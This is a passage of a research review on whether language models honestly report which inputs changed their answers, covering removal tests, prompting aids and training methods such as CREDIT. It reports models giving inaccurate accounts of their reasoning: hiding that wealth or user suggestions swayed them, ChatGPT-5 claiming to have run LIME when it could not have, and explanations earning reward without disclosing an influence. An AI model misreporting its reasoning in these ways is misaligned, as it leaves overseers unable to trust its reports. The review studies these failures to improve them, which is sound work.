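1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, their current values and plausible alternatives, and sorts the concepts into categories such as behaviour or identity.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question, either replacing one concept's value or removing the information, and leaves the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
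4. GPT-4o judges which concepts each explanation presents as influential.
5. A statistical model estimates the effects, on the assumption that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size across the dataset. A second one estimates the correlations and likewise shares information between questions. Both reduce the noise that comes from having few samples and few concepts per question.

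The researchers measured how faithful the explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were on two sets of 30 questions. One set came from a test of social bias, in which the model must choose between two people based on little evidence or decline to choose. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.56 and Claude 0.62. On the other set, taken from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 respectively. Each score has a 90% credible interval about 0.6 wide, and the intervals overlap, so the results don't establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave the most faithful explanations.

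One bias question describes a rich man and a low-income man who signed up to help with a bake sale. The poorer man asks someone to help him measure, the richer one checks the oven temperature a second time, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered "undetermined". Each table cell gives a concept's effect, followed by the share of explanations that cited it.

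| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's behavior, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. When Matton and colleagues removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. Mentioning that a man was poor had apparently led the models to answer "undetermined", but they attributed that answer to ambiguous evidence. The researchers interpret this as a hidden effect of safety training.

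The table also shows a weakness of the score. GPT-3.5 gets 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had an effect three-quarters the size of the largest. Claude gets 0.45 on a question where the concepts had little effect on its answers. The effects all round to 0.03, so the correlation depends on differences too small to mean anything. A faithful report in that case would name none of the concepts, but a correlation can't score that as correct. Most names in a long context will have no effect, so separate rates for omission and false attribution are more useful for entities.

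Across the bias questions, the explanations from both GPT models regularly cited people's behaviour, which would make a respectable justification, and left out their social identity, regardless of how much either affected the answers. Claude's explanations showed a similar mismatch on a medical question about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. They never mentioned her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32), but almost always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of further treatment (0.10).

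These results call for some caution because GPT-4o made occasional mistakes in editing and judging. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, for much the same reason that deleting one of two sentences about Tallinn shows no effect. And nobody asked the models whether wealth or mental status had mattered, so they didn't deny the influence of either by leaving it out of an explanation.

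### Suggestions that changed the answer

Zhou and colleagues ended each prompt with an instruction to add a line beginning "RELIED ON" that named any supplied information the answer depended on, or else read "none". The supplied information was a user's guess, in the form "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They asked each of 1,708 questions, about half of them trivia and half about common misconceptions, once with a correct guess and once with a wrong one.

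The influence labels came from the four-rerun rule described earlier. Removing the guess left only the bare question, so the same set of reruns could be used for both the correct and the wrong guess. Each model got its own labels because a guess that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

The researchers tested eleven frontier models between 5 and 8 October 2026, with default settings and no extra training.

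| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | Balanced accuracy | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 | 282 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 | 270 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 | 396 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 | 298 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 | 266 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 | 207 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 | 237 |
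| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 | 126 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 | 225 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 | 184 |

Nine of the eleven models mostly erred by leaving out influential suggestions, which they named in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named suggestions almost regardless of whether they had affected its answer. GPT-5.5 did best, but it missed nearly half of the influential suggestions and wrongly credited almost a quarter of the others.

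Formatting does not explain the low scores, because at least 98.9% of each model's responses had a readable "RELIED ON" line. When that line named nothing, the rest of the response mentioned following an influential suggestion in only 0–3% of rechecked cases. A stricter instruction did not help the open models much, but training did.

These reports are even less useful in practice because suggestions rarely changed an answer. For GPT-5.5, suggestions were influential in 270 of roughly 3,300 scored cases. At the rates in the table, when it reports that the user's suggestion influenced its answer, it is right only about one time in six. For Claude Opus 5.5, suggestions were influential in just under 4% of cases. When it reports that it relied on nothing, the chance that a suggestion was influential falls to about 3.5%, so the report is usually true but adds very little information.

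The nine models that seldom named suggestions did so more often when the influential suggestion was wrong (30% of cases) than when it was correct (13%). A model that recognises a correct suggestion as true may then treat it as prior knowledge, though this is only a guess. The difference matters for entities because the names in a reliable document will mostly point to correct answers.

Accuracy also depended on how the information reached the model. For eight of the models, the researchers put the answer in a note in the system prompt, which holds a developer's instructions. When the note presented the answer as a grading key, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the note in 92% of the cases where it influenced the model's response and never when it didn't, for a balanced accuracy of 0.96. When the note gave the answer simply as context, the model named it almost every time, whether or not it had mattered,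 and scored 0.52. These tests used only 105 questions, but the differences are too large to be noise. So we can't expect a model's score on suggestions to predict its score on information presented in other ways.

For documents, the closest evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was given science questions with passages arguing for a wrong answer. Before any training, it named the passage as an influence in 98% of cases where the passage had affected its answer and 65% of cases where it had not, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. On the 1,708 questions with user suggestions, it named only 6% of the suggestions that had affected its answer. It therefore tended to report too much influence from documents and too little from users, so false attribution would be the bigger worry for names in a supplied text.

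A user's suggestion is also easier to report on than an entity. It is a single item that states a complete answer, so the model makes only one yes-or-no judgement. A document may contain dozens of names, and some, like Delph Systems, matter only as links to other facts.

Entities also make the influence labels harder to get right. Zhou and colleagues had people review 100 errors made by a trained version of Qwen3-8B, and the reviewers doubted the label in eight of them. In most of those eight, the model had arguably given the same answer twice with different wording or detail, such as "Le Bourget" and "Paris, France", but the software that compared the answers recorded a change.

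## Entity lists, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning as aids

To answer a question such as "which entities did your answer depend on?", a model has to identify candidate entities, interpret "depend" and choose a form for its reply. Elicitation aids simplify this task. An entity list supplies the candidates, a stricter instruction defines dependence, worked examples show what a reply should look like, and a request to reason first lets the model write out intermediate steps before it replies.

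An aid given before the answer can also change how the model answers, and therefore which report is correct. A model that reasons from Delph Systems to Corvane to Tallinn may depend on all three names, even if it would have picked the only founding place in the text without reasoning first. Researchers therefore need to repeat the removal tests for each prompt, or ask for the report only after the model has answered.

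### Listing the entities first

A list of entities replaces open recall with a choice about each name. A model that has to produce the names itself may overlook Delph Systems, which points to no answer, but a list that includes it forces a choice. A list should therefore mostly reduce omissions, especially of entities that link one fact to another.

Giving the model a list of entities probably makes it name too many. Suppose a context has 100 entities, two of them influential. When asked an open question, the model names three entities, one of them influential. When given the list, it names both influential entities and 20 others. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.90, but precision falls from 1/3 to 1/11. The longer report is better for someone who plans to check every name with a removal test, but worse for someone who takes it at face value.

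No study appears to have compared self-reports with and without an entity list against removal labels. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tried a small change to the wording of their instruction. The standard version asks about information from the user, documents or passages, but not the system prompt. When they added it, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on system-prompt notes rose from 0.62 to 0.68 on 105 questions and from 0.59 to 0.63 on 500. The gain on the smaller set is within the noise. The change also pointed the model to a kind of source rather than a particular item, so it is weak evidence about entity lists.

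Others have proposed entity extraction as a way to get better answers. Koo, Yang and Park, in *Examining the Ability of Large Language Model on Entity-Based Question Answering*, describe a prompt sequence in three steps:

1. The model extracts the important entities from the question.
2. It finds the sentences of the context that contain those entities, and extracts further entities from them.
3. It answers from the full context, with all the extracted entities marked by asterisks.

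The proposal comes with no experimental results, so it shows how extraction changes the task but not whether it helps. Extraction can also miss linked facts. In the Corvane example, the question mentions Delph Systems, which appears only in the sentence about the purchase. That sentence adds Corvane to the list, but Tallinn is in a different sentence. The list would therefore omit Tallinn, the one entity that influenced the answer, unless the model repeated the search with Corvane. Marking names also changes the text the model reads, and might make the marked entities more influential than they would otherwise be.

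Extraction can also miss entities because texts often describe things without naming them. *IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) tested whether models can identify an entity from such descriptions. It used summaries of people's recorded memories with the names removed, so that "Pearl Harbor" became "a naval base in Hawaii", with the date and other clues left in. Asking models to reason step by step made them worse at the task. On a sample of 200, GPT-4o identified 33.5% of the entities from the full text and 12.9% from a single sentence, so an extraction step that works one sentence at a time would probably miss many unnamed entities. Most documents name their main entities at least once, so an ordinary list should have fewer gaps than these figures suggest. The benchmark measures only whether models can find entities, and a model could list every entity in a text without knowing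 which ones its answer depended on.

### An early test of worked examples

*Explaining LLM-based Question Answering via the self-interpretations of a model* (Garigliotti, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 60 questions whose answers are lists of entities. The model received three, five or ten Wikipedia passages, in one of three orders, and had to cite the passages it used. The prompt contained zero, one or two worked examples, each with a question, passages and a correct answer with citations. In some prompts, the model also had to explain why it thought its answer was right, and in others, it had to say what it would have answered if the passages had come in a different order.

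The table gives the F-score of the citations, averaged over the nine combinations of passage number and order.

| Prompt | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations only | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Also asks why | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Also asks about a different order | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Adding examples to the plain prompt did not improve the results, but adding them to the prompt that also asked about passage order helped slightly. Garigliotti calls these results mixed, and with 60 questions the differences could be noise. The scores measure whether the cited passages were relevant to the question, not whether they influenced the answer. GPT-3.5's answers to the extra questions are the part of its output closest to a self-report, but nobody graded them.

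### Examples and reasoning compared on matching records

The most thorough comparison of prompts comes from database research. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) gave this task to ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, using ten datasets on subjects including products, beers and restaurants. Two datasets described fictional books and car parts, which the models could not have seen in training, and one was a stress test with 105 fields per record.

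In this task, "entity" means the thing that both records describe. An answer can be attributed to the fields of the records, such as brand or title, or to individual words in them. Many fields contain names, so they are closer to entities than the words of a film review. But records are short and already divided into fields, while the entities in an ordinary document are scattered through its sentences.

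Every prompt asked the model for a yes-or-no answer, a score for each field or word, and an edited pair of records that would reverse the answer. The zero-shot prompt only explained these outputs. The chain-of-thought prompt also asked the model to write out its intermediate reasoning steps. The third prompt added ten worked examples with scores and edits, five of matching pairs and five of non-matching pairs. Because all three prompts required a score for every field or word, each effectively gave the model a full list of candidates. The study therefore cannot show how much such a list helps, but it does show that models still make errors when they have one.

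Teofili and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scored fields or words, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and measuring the F1 of the model's matching decisions after each deletion. If the model has ranked the right items highest, F1 drops early and the area under the F1 curve is small, so lower values are better. CERTA, in the last column, is a removal method described below. All figures are averages over the ten datasets.

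| Model | Unit | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Ten examples | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | fields | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT-5 | words | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | fields | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | words | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fields | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | words | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

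Prompts with ten examples gave better averages than the zero-shot prompt in all six rows, closing about a sixth to two-fifths of the gap to CERTA. The choice of prompt made little difference for Claude. Only two of its twelve pairwise comparisons between prompts were statistically significant, and in both the prompt with examples did better than zero-shot.

The results for chain of thought are harder to interpret. Teofili and colleagues write that it significantly improved the field scores of ChatGPT-5 and Llama, and that the differences mostly disappeared for words. Their published averages show nearly the opposite, with slightly worse results for fields and better ones for words. An average that got worse cannot be a significant improvement, so either the tests or the averages must contain an error. Two results account for much of the worsening on fields. Lower scores are better, and Llama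 scored 0.90 on the restaurant data with chain of thought, against 0.10 without it, while Claude scored 0.68 against 0.18 on one of the product datasets. Without those two datasets, both models score slightly better with chain of thought, at 0.25 against 0.31 for Llama and 0.18 against 0.22 for Claude. The two results may be misprints, or the reasoning may sometimes have led the model to a very bad ranking.

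Extra caution is warranted with Llama's figures because at least some are probably copying errors. Its published scores for edits to fields are identical to ChatGPT-5's on every dataset and prompt, and its scores for the removal methods are the same for fields as for words.

A more direct test is to apply the edits that the models said would reverse their answers. ChatGPT-5's edits to fields did so 71% of the time with the zero-shot prompt, 79% with chain of thought and 81% with ten examples. For Claude, the figures were 79%, 82% and 83%. Both aids therefore helped a little, but even with the examples, roughly one in five of these two models' edits failed to reverse the answer.

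The benefit from examples may also not carry over fully to entities in a text. All the records in a dataset have the same fields, so a model given examples from that dataset can learn that, say, the model number usually decides whether two cameras match, and then always give that field a high score. This would improve its scores without it learning anything about a particular decision. Documents have no fixed fields, so an example about Corvane and Tallinn gives the model little information about which names will matter in the next text.

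Examples also reduced the difference between Claude's scores on correct and wrong answers. With the zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, its score was better by almost 0.5 when its answer was correct, but with examples the difference was 0.09. This is hard to interpret because the measure is based on how much correctness the model loses, and an answer that is already wrong can't lose any.

### Reports that change with the prompt

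Teofili and colleagues also checked whether a model ranked the fields in the same order under different prompts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.61 to 0.66 across the three pairs of prompts, so about four-fifths of field pairs kept their order. Claude averaged 0.31 to 0.37, or about two-thirds of field pairs, compared with half by chance. Llama ranged from 0.29 between the zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts to 0.66 between the chain-of-thought prompt and the one with examples.

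Some of this disagreement is harmless, because tau counts a swap between two unimportant fields as much as one between the top two. That may be why no model exceeded 0.24 on the records with 105 fields, where most of the order is arbitrary. Chain of thought may also change how the model decides, in which case two different reports could both be right. But Claude's low agreement on records with only a few fields suggests that a single report from it depends partly on the choice of prompt.

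The models were even less consistent between scoring fields and scoring words. The researchers ranked the fields by the average score of their words and compared this with the model's ranking when it scored whole fields. Tau was 0.20 or less in 84 of 90 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Averaging is crude, because a title with one decisive word and ten ordinary ones gets a low average. Teofili and colleagues report that CERTA reached only 0.15 to 0.35 on the same check. For entities, it would be safer to ask about whole names than to add up scores for their words or tokens.

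A model's scores and its proposed edits should also agree to some extent, since a field that could reverse the answer ought to have a high score. Depending on the model and prompt, only 1% to 45% of the fields a model edited were among those it had scored highest, compared with 53% to 76% for CERTA. No prompt consistently improved the models' agreement. Worked examples raised it from 1% to 45% for Llama but lowered it from 36% to 14% for Claude.

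### Using a self-report to narrow a removal search

The removal methods in this study query the model many times with altered records. CERTA takes a pair of records that the model has judged, finds a third record that would get the opposite verdict, and copies that record's values into the pair until the verdict flips. It repeats this swap test with many replacement records, and a field's score is the share of flips in which that field had changed. Lemon is a version of LIME for records, and Minun looks for the shortest edit that reverses the verdict.

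All of these methods did significantly better than self-reports under any prompt. Lemon averaged 0.06 to 0.09 on the deletion measure (lower is better), while the best self-reports averaged 0.13. CERTA's edits reversed the answer every time, as expected, because CERTA keeps changing values until the answer flips. Minun's edits reversed it in 81% to 91% of cases. Methods that alter the input have an advantage when the test does too, but this weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because influence means that changing the input changes the answer.

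The drawback is that every altered record requires another run of the model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built Ellmer, which uses self-reports to select what to test.

1. Ask the model for scores with all three prompts, and take the k highest-scored items from each reply. For fields, k is half of all fields. For words, it is five.
2. Keep the k items that appear most often across the three replies.
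3. If the scores of these items add up to less than 0.5, increase k and try again.
4. Run CERTA, Lemon or Minun on the remaining items only.

With CERTA as the removal method, Ellmer averaged 0.03 to 0.06 on the deletion measure, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for CERTA alone, and its edits still reversed every answer. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of 10, while its results section claims that 10 to 100 times fewer tokens were processed. Self-reports can therefore be good enough to produce a shortlist even when they are too unreliable to use as explanations.

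The same approach should work for entities. Removing each of 100 entities separately takes 101 runs, including one with the full context. If three self-reports yielded a shortlist of ten, the total would fall to 14 runs: three for the reports, one with the full context and ten for the removals. The removals would also rule out any shortlisted entities that had no effect.

The removal tests cannot restore a name that the shortlist left out, so this method corrects false attributions but does not fix omissions. It would suit a model that names too many suggestions, such as GPT-5 mini, but not the models that left out most of the influential ones. For records, Ellmer avoids much of this problem by keeping half of the fields, a generous shortlist. A useful control would be to run the removal tests on a random shortlist of the same size, since the difference in results would show how much the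 self-reports contribute.

### Telling the model what counts as influence

Models may report badly because they misunderstand the question and name what supported the answer instead of what changed it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving the model a stricter instruction to name only information without which its final answer would have been different. They told it to write "none" if it would have given the same answer without the information, even if the information agreed with that answer or came up in its reasoning.

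They tested the instruction on three open models with no extra training for the task, again using user suggestions and labels from the four-rerun rule. The first three columns of figures show balanced accuracy under the standard instruction, then under the stricter one. The last column shows how often the models named influential and non-influential suggestions in the largest set, which overlaps with the other two.

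| Model | 105 questions | 500 questions | 1,708 questions | Named when influential / when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 6% / 1% → 19% / 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 56% / 19% → 78% / 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 22% / 15% → 25% / 17% |

Only Qwen3-8B improved on all three sets, and it still named just one in five influential suggestions. Qwen3-14B named more than twice as many non-influential suggestions as before, although the reworded instruction included an explicit warning against this.

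A milder version, which only said to name information if the answer would change without it, made Qwen3-14B name fewer suggestions. On the 105 questions, the model named 81% of influential suggestions under the standard instruction, 59% under the milder version and 97% under the stricter one. For non-influential suggestions, the figures were 21%, 16% and 46%. Both new versions state the same criterion, so the wording seems to have changed how readily the model named suggestions and not how well it could tell which ones mattered. Misunderstanding the question is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, at least for these models. Zhou and colleagues did not try the stricter wording on the eleven frontier models, some of which might follow it better.

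All three open models also reasoned at length before they answered, under every version of the instruction. The experiment shows that reports can stay close to chance even after long reasoning, but it can't show whether reasoning helped, because it has no condition without reasoning.

### Eliciting a report and instructing a procedure

Teofili and colleagues distinguish eliciting an explanation, where the prompt defines the kind of report but leaves the method to the model, from instructing one, where the prompt also specifies the method. "Which entities did your answer depend on?" is an example of eliciting. An example of instructing is "For each entity, imagine the text without it, answer the question again, and list the entity if your answer changes." The researchers chose eliciting because instructing would measure how well a model follows a procedure, not how reliable its explanations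 are without one. The stricter instruction in the experiments with suggestions still counts as eliciting, since it defines influence but gives no steps for finding it.

The preprint by Teofili and colleagues also includes an experiment that the published version leaves out. After each model had given its scores, they asked it to describe exactly how it had computed them, and collected 20 replies per model.

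- Claude consistently described a simple rule. It gave positive scores to fields on which the two records differed and negative scores to fields on which they agreed, with larger scores for the kinds of field that usually matter. It said that it had not run a formal algorithm.
- ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, and supplied the formulas. In several replies, it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb.
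- Llama named a different method from one record to the next, including word similarity, word overlap and setting every score to zero.

ChatGPT-5's claim can't be literally true, because LIME requires many separate runs on altered inputs and the model had produced its scores in a single reply. Claude's account is more believable, but it is another self-report and nobody checked it. If it is accurate, Claude used a rule that anyone could apply by reading the two records, without knowing how Claude had reached its verdict.

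Teofili and colleagues conclude that the models' inability to carry out a proper procedure is a root cause of their unreliable reports. Twenty replies per model are weak evidence for this, and none of the experiment's prompts told the models to follow a procedure. The preprint's own conclusion is more cautious and leaves the cause open.

Whether a prompt elicits or instructs doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which entities mattered, as long as the names are right. But a model instructed to predict what it would have answered without "Tallinn" still has "Tallinn" in its context, where the name can affect what it writes, and the prediction can be wrong. If the model can instead call a fresh copy of itself on the edited text, it doesn't need to predict, but the result is a removal test rather than a self-report.

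## Training models to report what changed their answers

Besides changing the prompt, researchers can train the model on the results of removal tests so that it learns to predict them.

### CREDIT

Zhou and colleagues call their training method CREDIT. It has four steps.

1. Give the model a question, a piece of information that points to an answer, and the instruction to end with a "RELIED ON" line.
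2. Use the four-rerun rule to label the information influential or non-influential, and drop the unclear cases.
3. Rewrite only the last line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the line says "none".
4. Fine-tune the model on its own responses with the corrected lines, using at most two non-influential examples for each influential one.

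The labels need no human annotators. The information took four forms in training: a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a web search result and another AI's answer. The same four reruns of each question were enough to label all four forms. Qwen3-8B's training set had 27,498 examples.

The table shows results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions, before and after training.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omission rate | False-attribution rate |
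|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

The models' answers were about as accurate as before. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, including the misconceptions that the training data did not cover, the four trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. The best frontier model, which was not trained for the task, scored 0.66 on the same set.

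On that larger set, the trained Qwen3-8B named as influences 68% of the suggestions that were influential and 10% of those that weren't. Just over a quarter of the suggestions it saw were influential, so it was right about 70% of the time when it named one. With the same error rates, a model swayed as rarely as Claude Opus 5.5 would be right only about 20% of the time.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last line of each training example with the last line of another example chosen at random. After training on these examples, Qwen3-8B named 22% of suggestions whether or not they had mattered, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The improvement therefore came from the labels, not from practice at writing the line. Labels based on one rerun instead of four worked nearly as well (0.83).

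### Dependence and agreement

A model could also score well by saying that a suggestion influenced its answer whenever the two match. This rule scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. On the larger set, it beat both trained DeepSeek models, by 0.87 to 0.80 and 0.82 to 0.79. Overall balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise when its answer depends on a suggestion.

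A better test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, on which the matching rule scores 0.50 by construction. On the larger set, training raised balanced accuracy on these answers from 0.52 to 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.61 to 0.75 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.55 to 0.69 for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. These smaller gains are more relevant to documents, since an answer based on a document will usually agree with it. In the Corvane example, a matching rule would always attribute the answer to Tallinn and never to Corvane.

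Agreement also explains most of the remaining false attributions. The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 responses across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Of these errors, 142 were false attributions, and 139 of those were on answers that agreed with the information. People reviewed 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model would have given the same answer anyway. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer it had taken from the information as its own knowledge. For example, when a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, the model gave that answer and reported relying on nothing, although it answered Bobby Ewing in all four reruns without the suggestion.

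Both types of error were more common when the model was unsure of the answer. Among agreeing answers, it wrongly reported 40% of non-influential information as influential when three of the four reruns gave the same answer, compared with 16% when all four did.

### Transfer to other kinds of information

The next table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after training on user suggestions alone, and after training on all four forms. The last three rows cover kinds of information that its training did not include.

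| Kind of information | Untrained | Suggestions only | All four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Web search result | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag marking a "verified answer" | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Answer from a self-described professor | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting search results. It had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none", and on a separate set of questions it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 influential search results.

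Training on all four forms helped with two of the three unseen kinds, but these gains depend partly on wording. When the templates were reworded, the gain fell from 0.24 to 0.04 for the tag and from 0.11 to 0.08 for the professor. The untrained model already did better on the new wordings than on the original ones, which explains some of the drop.

The results for passages are more encouraging. On the science questions with misleading passages, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 over three training runs. The trained models still named 86–92% of influential passages, while the false attribution rate fell from 65% to 21–38%. Training on suggestions alone reduced balanced accuracy to 0.56.

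Zhou and colleagues also gave models two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. Three models scored 0.61 to 0.67 before training and 0.75 to 0.79 after. But when the piece that influenced the answer was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models named it only 8–9% of the time.

### Training the reasoning instead

Another method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. In their version, Zhou and colleagues took each example where the user's suggestion influenced the answer and added a statement to the reasoning that the suggestion "is shaping my answer here". The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 when they judged its reasoning, but 0.50 when they judged its "RELIED ON" line, because it named none of the influential suggestions there.

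The training data could have caused this, since the final line was still "none" in 59% of the influential examples. The researchers therefore repeated the training without teaching the model to reproduce that line. The scores were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.50. The model could write that a suggestion was shaping its answer and then, with that sentence still in its context, report that it had relied on nothing.

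CREDIT has a milder version of this problem. The reasoning often includes a draft of the final line. After training, the draft and the final line contradicted each other in 26% of responses that had a draft, up from 2%. In one case, the draft correctly credited a "verified answer" tag, but the final line was "none".

### Rewarding explanations that match the intervention

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap between detecting an influence and disclosing it. They inserted either a random word or a biased remark, such as a teacher's opinion, into multiple-choice questions. They first trained Qwen3-8B to say yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. After training, its replies correlated with the truth at 0.55 for words and 0.59 for remarks. But when models trained this way explained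 their answers in ordinary prose, they often left out influences they could detect.

The next stage of training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several explanations for an answer, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation gets a reward if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not. The answer is already fixed and training applies only to the explanation, so the model can't get the reward by choosing a different answer.

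The scores below are correlations between influence and mention, where 0 means no relationship. The last column gives scores on two datasets not used in training.

| Insertion | Model | Before | After | After, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Biased remark | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
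| Biased remark | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

When influential and non-influential cases are equally common, a correlation of φ corresponds to a balanced accuracy of ½ + φ√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of explanations that mention the insertion. The square root is at most ½, so a correlation of 0.66 means a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83, which is close to CREDIT's results.

The paper describes transfer to new datasets as consistent, but only one of the four results is strong. It also reports that training Llama on random words helped with biased remarks, and takes this as a sign that the model learned an abstract rule. But in the published table, it was training on remarks that raised the score on words (0.05 to 0.18), while training on words barely changed the score on remarks (0.04 to 0.06).

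The influence labels came from the model before training, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores used the trained model's answers or the original model's. Another problem is that the reward counts any mention of the insertion. In one example, the odd word "tutorially" in an answer option made Llama reject that option. The trained model earned the reward for saying that Remy, the person in the question, would not worry about a "tutorially fashion", without saying that the word had changed its choice. This reward would work poorly for entities, because almost any explanation of where Corvane began will mention Corvane.

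Zhou and colleagues tried the same reward on the "RELIED ON" line, without balancing the cases or fixing the answer first, and balanced accuracy stayed at 0.51. In about 79% of cases the suggestion had not influenced the answer, so a model that never named a suggestion received most of the reward. They draw no conclusion about the original method, since they left out parts of it.

### Predicting the answer without a hint

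Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B" to multiple-choice exam questions and ran a target model on each question with and without the hint. They then trained an explainer model to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. They worded the hints so that the answer changed in roughly half of the cases.

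The explainer could start as a copy of the target or as a different model. A prediction is an exact match only if both of its parts are correct. The F1 column scores only the prediction of whether the answer changes.

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 |
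| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 63.8% | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4 |

Each model's own copy explained it best. The copies averaged 73.6% exact matches, compared with 57.4% for the other model. These averages even out differences in how good each explainer is and how hard each target is to predict. Training changed only the explainer, so each copy learned to describe the model it had been before training.

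Li and colleagues call this advantage privileged access. But a copy of Qwen can predict the answer Qwen would give without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama has to predict Qwen's mistakes. The copy could therefore do better because it shares Qwen's knowledge and tendencies, even if it can't detect how the hint affected the original answer.

### A general predictor of influence?

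The same doubt applies to CREDIT. A model might learn, for example, that suggestions tend to matter on obscure questions and base its reports on that pattern, without any access to how it reached a particular answer. The shuffled-label control doesn't rule this out, because a model would also need correct labels to learn such a pattern.

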